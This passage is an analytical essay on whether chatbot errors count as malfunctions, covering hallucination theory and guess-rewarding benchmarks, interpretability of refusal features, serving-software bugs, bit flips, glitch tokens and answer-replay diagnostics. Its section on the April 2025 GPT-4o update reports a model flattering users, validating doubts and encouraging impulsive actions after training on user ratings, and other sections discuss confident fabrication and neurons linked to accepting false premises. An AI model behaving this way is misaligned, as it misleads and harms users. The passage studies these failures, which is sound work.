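A model that wrote "I don't know" about the 20 stations would make no errors. This is consistent with the bound because $\delta$ would be 0.2, since the model would accept everything it wrote but only 80% of the full text. Pre-training penalizes such a model, though, because the missing dates occur in the kind of text the model is meant to match, and giving them no probability makes the loss enormous. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by some common factor and then rescaling would reduce the loss.

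In practice, nobody can count the facts that a training text leaves out, so Kalai and colleagues estimate them with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that occur exactly once indicates how likely the next example is to be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model with only pre-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays the model saw once helps estimate how many it never saw, and doesn't mean that the model forgets the ones it saw once.

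The theorem behind the 20% figure subtracts some allowances, which matter when there is little data. With $N$ training examples, 364 wrong dates for each person and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This is about 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues explain some other errors differently. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and correctly counted one D, so they attribute the mistake mainly to DeepSeek-V3 being poorly suited to the task.

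The goldfish answer is different again, because the falsehood is in the training text. Kalai and colleagues mention that models copy such errors, but their paper does not analyze this formally. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no independent notion of truth and treats whatever the source text can contain as fact. In that framework, "three seconds" would not be a hallucination.

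### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pre-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

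OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but if each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the other model −4.

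Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and a chatbot that is 80% sure of a date should give it, since its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The expected score is then $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, so the chatbot should abstain.

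This work makes it very plausible that most wrong dates have what Deming would call a common cause, meaning that the same training produced both the right and the wrong dates without anything having to break. But the proof treats a model only as a set of probabilities over statements and makes no assumptions about its internal workings, so it can't establish that false and true answers arise through the same internal steps.

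### Familiar names and the decision to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the steps seem to differ. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model from "features", units that are easier to interpret than its neurons. They then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to check what the features did.

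One group of features promotes replies in which the model says it cannot answer. These features are active by default whenever a user addresses the model, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the refusal is suppressed because the name is familiar, and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess.

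The model made a similar error without any interference when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though less than they had been for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without interference, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name it apparently did not recognize.

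Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features by large amounts to affect the output, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Independent evidence supports part of the mechanism, however. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Google's Gemma 2 models. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature in the smaller model, it refused almost every question about players, films, songs and cities it did not recognize. They found similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma features came from models that had only been pre-trained, so chat training seems to have repurposed an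 existing mechanism.

Some models answer by default, even when they lack the fact. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, and all the questions it declined were about events after its training text ended. Kazei searched 32,768 features and found several that go with refusals but none that marks a false answer. In this model, false answers seem to come from the usual process of answering when the fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that later training determines which behavior is the default.

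The search was limited because the features captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal states. *HalluSAE* (2026) used a larger set of about 131,000 features and reports that some correspond to particular kinds of false answer, such as a shifted number or a confusion between two entities. Finding no marker in one small model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

### Two routes to a false answer

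In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise most directly. They gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To see how much each answer depended on the person or thing named, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a false answer "associated" if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

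An associated answer might be that Obama was born in Chicago. His name and the city often occur together in the training text, and the same kind of link helps the model answer correctly when asked where he studied. An unassociated answer might be that Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing, was born in Portland.

Unassociated and associated falsehoods look very different inside the model. With Llama, existing detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 at distinguishing unassociated falsehoods from correct answers, but between 0.48 and 0.69 for associated ones. Guessing would score 0.5. When trained to decline questions that had led to false answers while still answering the rest, the model learned to decline 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones.

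Some of this similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers, because they called an answer associated only if it relied heavily on the name. They recognized this and also disrupted other stages of the computation, where associated falsehoods again behaved much like correct answers. The boundary between associated and unassociated answers is still rather arbitrary. Because it is an average, some correct answers must also fall on the unassociated side, and a few of those may be lucky guesses.

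If "process" means the internal steps behind an answer, the first premise is therefore true of some hallucinations and false of others. Only about 16% of Llama's false answers were of the associated kind. But these were much more common for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about more often. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

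Other researchers have looked for a small part of the model that is responsible for false answers. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) could predict false answers fairly well from less than 0.1% of a model's neurons. With Gemma 3 4B, these neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Strengthening them generally made models more compliant, so that they more often accepted false premises, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. The neurons also predicted false answers before chat training, which suggests that they arise in pre-training.

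Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They could also predict false answers, but the neurons they found were not special. Of the 22 they selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected, and a different statistical method mostly picked different neurons. Switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. This effect is small, and one would expect accuracy to rise if these neurons cause false answers, though extra refusals, which were scored as incorrect, may explain part of the drop. Nobody has yet isolated a part of a language model that one could repair to stop it from hallucinating.

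### A misfire in a working part

The Karpathy answer looks like a good candidate for a malfunction in a system that otherwise works as trained. Chat training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline when it lacks the answer. The known-answer features stopped it from declining here, and the cause is in the weights.

But the features may have responded to Karpathy's name as they always respond to familiar names. As with the goslings that followed a scientist's boots, whether the features malfunctioned depends on how we describe their function. They worked if their function is to detect familiar names, but failed if it is to detect questions that the model can answer. Either function would help explain why training favored the features, because a model can usually answer some questions about people whose names it recognizes.

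Any such detector also has to trade false answers against unnecessary refusals. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions about famous people and has the right answer to 900 of them. If a familiar name always suppresses the refusal, it gives 900 correct answers and 100 false ones. A stricter setting might prevent 60 of the false answers but also 150 of the correct ones, leaving 750 correct and 40 false. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses one, the first setting scores 800 and the second 710. If a false answer loses nine points, the first scores 0 and the second 390. A detector with either setting could be working properly, like a smoke alarm that sounds for burnt toast because its maker preferred false alarms to missed fires.

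It therefore seems best to say that the features failed on this occasion but were not broken. The case would be different if they had once reliably distinguished famous people's papers and an update had made them less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of such a change, but they were not looking for one.

The mechanism criterion doesn't settle the matter either. The Karpathy answer is normal if the normal explanation of an answer is only that a familiar name suppressed the refusal, but anomalous if the explanation also requires that the model then retrieved a fact about the person. An engineer would probably prefer the second explanation, but the work of Cheang and colleagues suggests that it may be hard to test for. A model is likely to associate a famous paper on deep learning with a famous researcher in the field.

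### Does a malfunction require a departure?

The second premise depends even more on what "process" means. In the broadest sense, the misconfigured server also followed the normal process, because it predicted tokens and drew them at random. If that ruled out a malfunction, garbled text would not be a malfunction either. In the narrowest sense, many false answers depart from the steps that normally produce true ones, so the first premise fails.

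The argument is most convincing if "process" refers to the weights, software and settings that the developers put in place. Nearly all hallucinations come from the same process in this sense, while the garbled answers do not. But then the second premise is doubtful. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain division problems. A table built into the chip lacked some entries, so the same circuits that divided most numbers correctly had divided a few incorrectly since they left the factory. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips. It would be odd to deny that the chips malfunctioned just because they had not changed.

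A defender of the argument could reply that the chips departed from what Intel's engineers intended, and that this departure is the one that matters. That would save the second premise but threaten the conclusion, because developers do not intend their chatbots to state falsehoods either. OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behavior, the Model Spec, state that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong, so a confident false date departs from what OpenAI intended.

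It matters whether such a guideline is a requirement or only a hope. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) think ChatGPT will inevitably make some factual mistakes, given the amount of training data and the limited resources for correcting the model afterward. They describe it as a system designed to work most of the time. A single error doesn't show that such a system is broken, just as one wrong forecast doesn't show that a weather forecaster's method is broken.

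Kalai and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with pre-training alone, because a model trained further can abstain. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it. In the more realistic SimpleQA comparison, the other model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini and was only two percentage points less accurate, so many of o4-mini's errors were avoidable in the sense Floridi and colleagues apply to designs.

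The argument therefore refutes the idea that something breaks each time a chatbot hallucinates. But a model as a whole could still be malfunctioning, even when it works as it usually does, if it falls short of what people can justifiably expect of a chatbot.

### Bullshit, issues and irregularities

People who agree about how false answers arise still disagree about what to call them. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to "hallucination" because it suggests the system tried to perceive the world and failed. They object to "confabulation" because it suggests something exceptional happens when an answer is false, whereas the model predicts words the same way when the answer is true.

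Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt uses for speech made without concern for the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which is not. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

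On this view, a correct answer is bullshit too, so the word describes the process and cannot be used to pick out the errors. That is consistent with the first premise, but the description fits Claude 3.5 Haiku less well, because the model has a circuit that blocks answers about unfamiliar people. The circuit does not amount to a concern for truth, but it makes the model's output depend on whether the model is likely to have the relevant information.

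Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things are not similar enough, because nobody can say which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or because the thing used for comparison is unclear. They conclude that none of the mental metaphors helps us understand chatbots' factual mistakes, and ask what we would lose by giving them up.

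Their own classification is closer to an engineer's. A hardware defect is physical, while a bug makes software run in a way its programmers did not intend. They think a false answer usually comes from neither, and more likely arises because training did not pick up the patterns that accuracy requires. They hesitate even to say "error", which they take to imply a flaw in how the software was developed, and suggest the looser "issue". That word avoids the wrong diagnosis but gives none, since it covers both a slow website and an invented medical dose. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) is more informative about causes, and traces hallucinations to the limits of a model's knowledge, its data, its way of generating text and the goals of its training.

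*'AI lost the prompt!'* (Ariso and Bannister, 2025) distinguishes errors from irregularities in AI outputs. The distinction is borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked that if a friend suddenly imagined having lived for years in some quite different place, we would call this a mental disturbance, not a mistake. A mistake makes sense against a background of things the person gets right. Users find irregularities incomprehensible because they violate certainties that meaningful language depends on. Saying that the station opened in 1847 instead of 1874 would be an error. Saying that it opened in 1874 and that no year has ever had that number would be an irregularity.

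A bizarre error can come from a model that is working normally. When Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", some answers were as high as 6 and 7. It is hard to imagine a literate adult making that mistake, but a model receives the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters, which makes the mistake less mysterious. A broken server, on the other hand, can produce a wrong date that looks like an ordinary slip. How strange an error looks is useful for predicting whether it will confuse people, but it is a poor guide to the cause.

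### An update that made flattery common

Hallucinations have been common since the first chatbots, but in April 2025 another bad behavior became common within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

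OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the chatbot's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o became sycophantic without any server failing, after OpenAI combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a forum post from that week, repeats OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

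Automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison praised the company's account of the incident, comparing it to a report on a service outage, but for a "personality bug".

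The criteria give different verdicts on the flattering replies:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Normal for the new version, but abnormal compared with the old one |
| Designers' intentions | Malfunction, because OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy |
| Selection by training | Probably no malfunction, because the rewards favored agreeable replies |
| Copies and designs | No copy was faulty, but the new version was, since the old one avoided the effect |
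| Stability | Malfunction, because the behavior changed suddenly and nobody intended the change |
| Mechanism | Unknown, because OpenAI did not publish an analysis of the model's internals |

OpenAI wanted replies that served users well, but some of its training rewarded replies that users liked. If a model's function came from its training, the flattery would be a success. Hardly anybody at OpenAI seems to have seen it that way, and the company blamed its own choices in training and testing rather than a failure by the model to learn.

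The avoidability test is unusually easy to apply here because a better design already existed and OpenAI could restore it within a day. Critics of a hallucinating chatbot have to argue that a better design is possible. The stability criterion also works well, but only because the flattery began suddenly.

OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing exactly which change had caused the trouble, and it was still investigating when it published its account. Developers can't fix hallucinations by restoring an earlier version of a chatbot, because every earlier version hallucinated too.

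## Rare outputs from a broken process

Restoring an earlier version also does not prevent the odd words that a working chatbot sometimes produces by chance. If each text token has a 0.001 chance of being odd, about 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one odd token. If the chance is one in a million, about 5 answers in 10,000 do. The misconfigured server garbled a similar share, 4 in 10,000, so you could not tell which system had the fault by counting strange answers.

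Top-p sampling limits how improbable these accidents can be. Suppose the threshold is $t$ and the vocabulary has $V$ text tokens. A token with probability $p$ stays in the draw only if the more probable ones add up to less than $t$. That token and all the less probable ones then share more than $1-t$ of the probability, and none of them has more than $p$, so

$$p > \frac{1-t}{V}$$

With a threshold of 0.999 and a vocabulary of 250,000, $p$ has to be more than 4 in a billion. Software that works correctly can therefore put a French word with a probability of 0.001 into an English answer, but can never choose a token with a probability of one in a trillion.

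### Faults in serving software

The three bugs in Anthropic's postmortem overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The fault stayed the same, but its effects went from rare to fairly common. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than the averages suggest.

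The second bug resembled the invented example of the Tuesday garbling. A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. An English answer could have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. The setting affected Sonnet 4 for about a week before engineers undid the change. Anthropic did not publish what share of answers the bug garbled.

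The third bug was in a compiler. Some steps of the calculation used 16 bits for each number and others used 32, so they could give different results for which text token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes excluded from the selection. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could also change whether the bug appeared.

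User complaints led Anthropic to the problem. Its own tests had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong.

ChatGPT had a more conspicuous failure in February 2024, when users posted screenshots of long, nonsensical replies. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces them to an optimization that made some low-level routines give incorrect results on certain chip configurations. The model then chose slightly wrong numbers, which stand for text tokens, so the words made no sense together. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI announced an investigation one evening and reported a fix the next morning.

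*Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes similar faults in 2026, when users of the Chinese model GLM-5 got garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. The company's engineers could not reproduce the faults under ordinary conditions, but when they simulated heavy traffic, the faults appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was a memory conflict. A server keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a store called the KV cache. Under load, it could reuse part of that store for one request while data for another were still arriving there.

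In January 2026 Amigo AI, which builds agents on other companies' models, reported occasional garbled replies. According to its incident log (reproduced in Pingoru, 2026), they made up about 0.1% of messages in one region. The company attributed them to a hardware problem combined with a change to the prompt. The new prompt used a different set of characters, which changed where the text split into tokens. The prompt change was deliberate and might have been harmless on sound hardware. Amigo AI resolved the incident by moving the affected prompts to another model.

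A service can also count as operational while it produces nonsense. When users of xAI's chatbot Grok reported bizarre replies in August 2026, the company said its services remained operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).

### Flipped bits

A server can garble text even if its software and settings are correct. High-energy particles or decaying silicon can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If the hardware then gives a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call this silent data corruption.

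Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, deliberately flipped bits in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. They measured the effect on answers to 13 sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming. In each trial of the main experiment, they flipped one bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. The largest falls were about four points on the multiple-choice sets and five in programming. Some of the apparent robustness comes from the tasks, since a flip after the first token is too late to change a multiple-choice answer.

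The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it hits. In the 16-bit format that Huang and colleagues mostly used, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (the scale of the number), and ten give the remaining digits. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768. One model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 62.8% when the researchers flipped the highest exponent bit, and at least 80.5% when they flipped any other. Similarly, the few flips that the detector in *LM-Fix* (2025) missed were mostly in the least significant bits, and they made no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text.

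The model's structure also dampens many errors. When Huang and colleagues put the fault in the early or middle layers, accuracy stayed fairly steady, but it dropped when they put the fault in the last three or four, where few later calculations remain to reduce its effect. An error that reaches the final scores matters only if it changes which token the software chooses, and a small change won't do that when the top token is far ahead.

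A flip in an intermediate result directly corrupts a single step of the calculation, while a flip in a stored weight makes that copy of the model differ from all the others until somebody reloads the weights. This is about as clear a case of a faulty copy as AI offers, though someone who thinks software cannot malfunction would blame the memory chip. The symptoms can be less clear. Huang and colleagues noticed that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese. A user who saw that could not have told whether the cause was a flipped bit, a wrong setting like Anthropic's, or an ordinary random draw.

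Corruption during training is harder to locate afterward. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect training at that scale every week or two. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) introduced faults into the matrix multiplications of a training run. Some caused a brief spike in the loss, while others left the weights permanently different from what they would have been. Every copy of the finished model inherits such a difference, so comparing copies would not reveal that the hardware had failed.

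### Tokens that training hardly touched

Glitch tokens are the hardest case for the criteria. They are entries in a model's vocabulary that make it respond strangely, for example by failing to repeat a word. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a model about "fortawesome", which is a single token, and it described a game about building forts. When they added a space and wrote "fort awesome", the model gave the relevant answer and described a library of icons.

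The problem starts with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging fragments that often occur together. For example, it forms "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure", and the fragment gets its own vocabulary entry. The tokenizer normally goes on to complete the word, so the fragment probably rarely appears alone in the model's input.

Each vocabulary entry has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model, and training adjusts that list mainly when the entry occurs in the text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to entries that occur too rarely for their embeddings to become stable. One way to look for such entries is to add dummy entries that never occur in the training text, then find the real entries with the most similar embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025) used this method to compare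 two tokenizers and found far fewer suspect entries in the one whose vocabulary included some multi-word phrases.

Tang and colleagues instead tested behavior by asking ten models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Depending on the model, 11.9% to 19.5% of entries failed at least one test, and about 7% to 10% failed plain repetition. The repetition failures are the safer measure of glitch tokens, because models that read text in chunks often miscount letters for other reasons. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passed the counting test, so the failures seem to depend on the particular token. Even so, failing a test does not prove that an entry was under-trained.

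Some reports of glitch tokens in current models may also describe something else. Tang and colleagues cite a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as evidence that the problem persists in Claude Opus 5. According to the post, the prompt "see the below" produces very strange replies because the model treats it as unfinished text and continues it. The post identifies no under-trained token.

The criteria give different answers for "fortawesome", a real glitch token. The model has handled it the same way since training ended, so it isn't a malfunction by the stability criterion. Under the frequency criterion, the answer depends on the reference class, as it does for any odd string that always gets gibberish in reply. The mechanism criterion favors calling it a malfunction. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier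 work in which glitch tokens produced clearly abnormal activity in a model's middle layers and in its attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others.

Even if parts of a network get their functions from training, it would be strange to say that an embedding can't malfunction just because training hardly changed it and may have given it no function. Embeddings can be judged by a better standard than most parts of a network, because a vocabulary contains many of them to compare. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models that Tang and colleagues tested, 218,869 entries passed all three tests and 29,451 did not. Embeddings normally provide the rest of the network with information about what text it has received, and those in the second group do this badly.

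The repair supports this conclusion. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, so the rest of the network could usually process the same text when it was tokenized differently. The substitution also shows that the flaw was avoidable. It is odd to call the entry broken when it never worked, but we would also call a toaster broken if it left the factory with a dead heating element.

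### Replaying an answer

When a strange answer does arrive, engineers can check whether chance is a credible explanation. They need a reference implementation, which is the same model on hardware and software that they have good reason to trust. The procedure has four steps:

1. Retrieve the exact input, including the instructions and the earlier conversation, along with the answer and the sampling settings.
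2. Feed the input and the recorded answer to the reference implementation, and calculate the probability of each text token given everything before it.
3. Find the first token with a very low probability. Later ones may look normal only because they follow from it.
4. Work out whether the sampling rule could have chosen that token, and how often it should do so.

The second step scores the recorded answer instead of generating a new one, so the answer can look impossible on a sound machine even if the fault doesn't recur. This matters because some faults can't be reproduced on demand, like the one in GLM-5 that needed heavy traffic.

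Suppose the reference gives a Thai character a probability of $10^{-12}$ at each of 500 positions in an English answer. If the software draws from the whole vocabulary, the character would appear in about one answer in 2 billion. If it actually appears in one in 10,000, it appears 200,000 times as often as expected. With top-p sampling, it should not appear at all.

An engineer who notices one strange character has to count all the others that would have seemed equally strange. If 20,000 characters each had a probability of $10^{-12}$, at least one of them would appear in about 1 answer in 100,000 without a cutoff. A rate of 1 in 10,000 for all of them together would then be only ten times the expected rate, which is still suspicious, but much less so than the same rate for one character.

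The table applies the test to four cases, with invented probabilities.

| What appeared | Reference probability | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A French word in an English answer | 0.001 | A credible draw |
| 1847 as the opening year, instead of 1874 | 0.18 | A credible draw, although the answer is false |
| A Thai character in an English answer | $10^{-12}$ | A fault in the serving software, settings or hardware |
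| A game about forts, in reply to "fortawesome" | 0.9 | No sign of a serving fault, so look at the weights |

This test could also sort the 40 garbled answers from the Tuesday. The 10 or so that came from ordinary sampling would contain only stray characters that the sampling rule allows. Most of the other 30 would probably contain at least one character that the rule excludes.

Small rounding differences between the reference and the live server are expected, but they will not turn a probability of $10^{-12}$ into a likely choice. Anthropic's engineers made a similar comparison when they isolated the compiler bug. They wrote a short program that gave wrong results on Google's specialized chips and correct results on ordinary processors.

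Replaying every answer in full would take a lot of compute, so some systems run partial checks while the model is running. Huang and colleagues had the server generate the first token twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82.2% of the faults that reduced accuracy and added 3.4% to the wait for the first token. In most of the missed cases, the fault had corrupted the stored context, so both attempts started from the same bad data. A replay from the original text on another machine would avoid this problem.

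GLM-5's developers detected malfunctions using a signal they already had from speeding up generation, in which a faster method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted unusually few drafted tokens when the text was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive, so an answer can also be untypical because it is too predictable. Their monitor stops a long answer if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens, and any answer if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%.

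### What a replay misses

A fault can produce a plausible token. Suppose the compiler bug removes 1874 from the draw when someone asks about the station. The chatbot then answers 1847 about 92% of the time. A replay gives that year a probability of 0.18, so the answer looks like ordinary bad luck.

Engineers can detect this only by pooling many answers. If the reference, after applying the sampling rule, gives the top token a probability of 0.80 at each of 1,000 steps, a working server should choose that token about 800 times, with a standard deviation of about 13. A bug that removes the token in 5% of cases lowers the count to about 760, roughly three standard deviations below what is expected. If the bug removes it in only 0.8% of cases, a gap of three standard deviations takes about 35,000 steps to appear. Even then, nobody can tell which of the wrong years came from the bug.

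Replaying the recorded input also misses anything that went wrong before the model received it. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, although the servers that ran the model were unaffected. Each token of a forgetful reply could have been a plausible sample from the model's probabilities, given a history with the reasoning missing. To find the fault, an engineer would have to compare the input with what the tool was meant to send.

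In April, Anthropic also told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the model worse at programming, with a 3% drop on one evaluation. The model received exactly the input the company meant to send, so comparing the intended and actual input would not have revealed the problem, which was the company's poor choice of instructions.

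A replay also can't detect faults in the weights, because the reference implementation uses the same weights. It will reproduce the effects of a flipped bit that corrupted a training run, just as it reproduces the effects of a glitch token or the goldfish answer. Tang and colleagues' repair for glitch tokens suggests a further test, replaying the question with the same text split into different tokens. If the model now describes the icon library, the fault is in one vocabulary entry. Splitting "goldfish" differently would probably not change the answer, because the model learned the three-second story from what people wrote.
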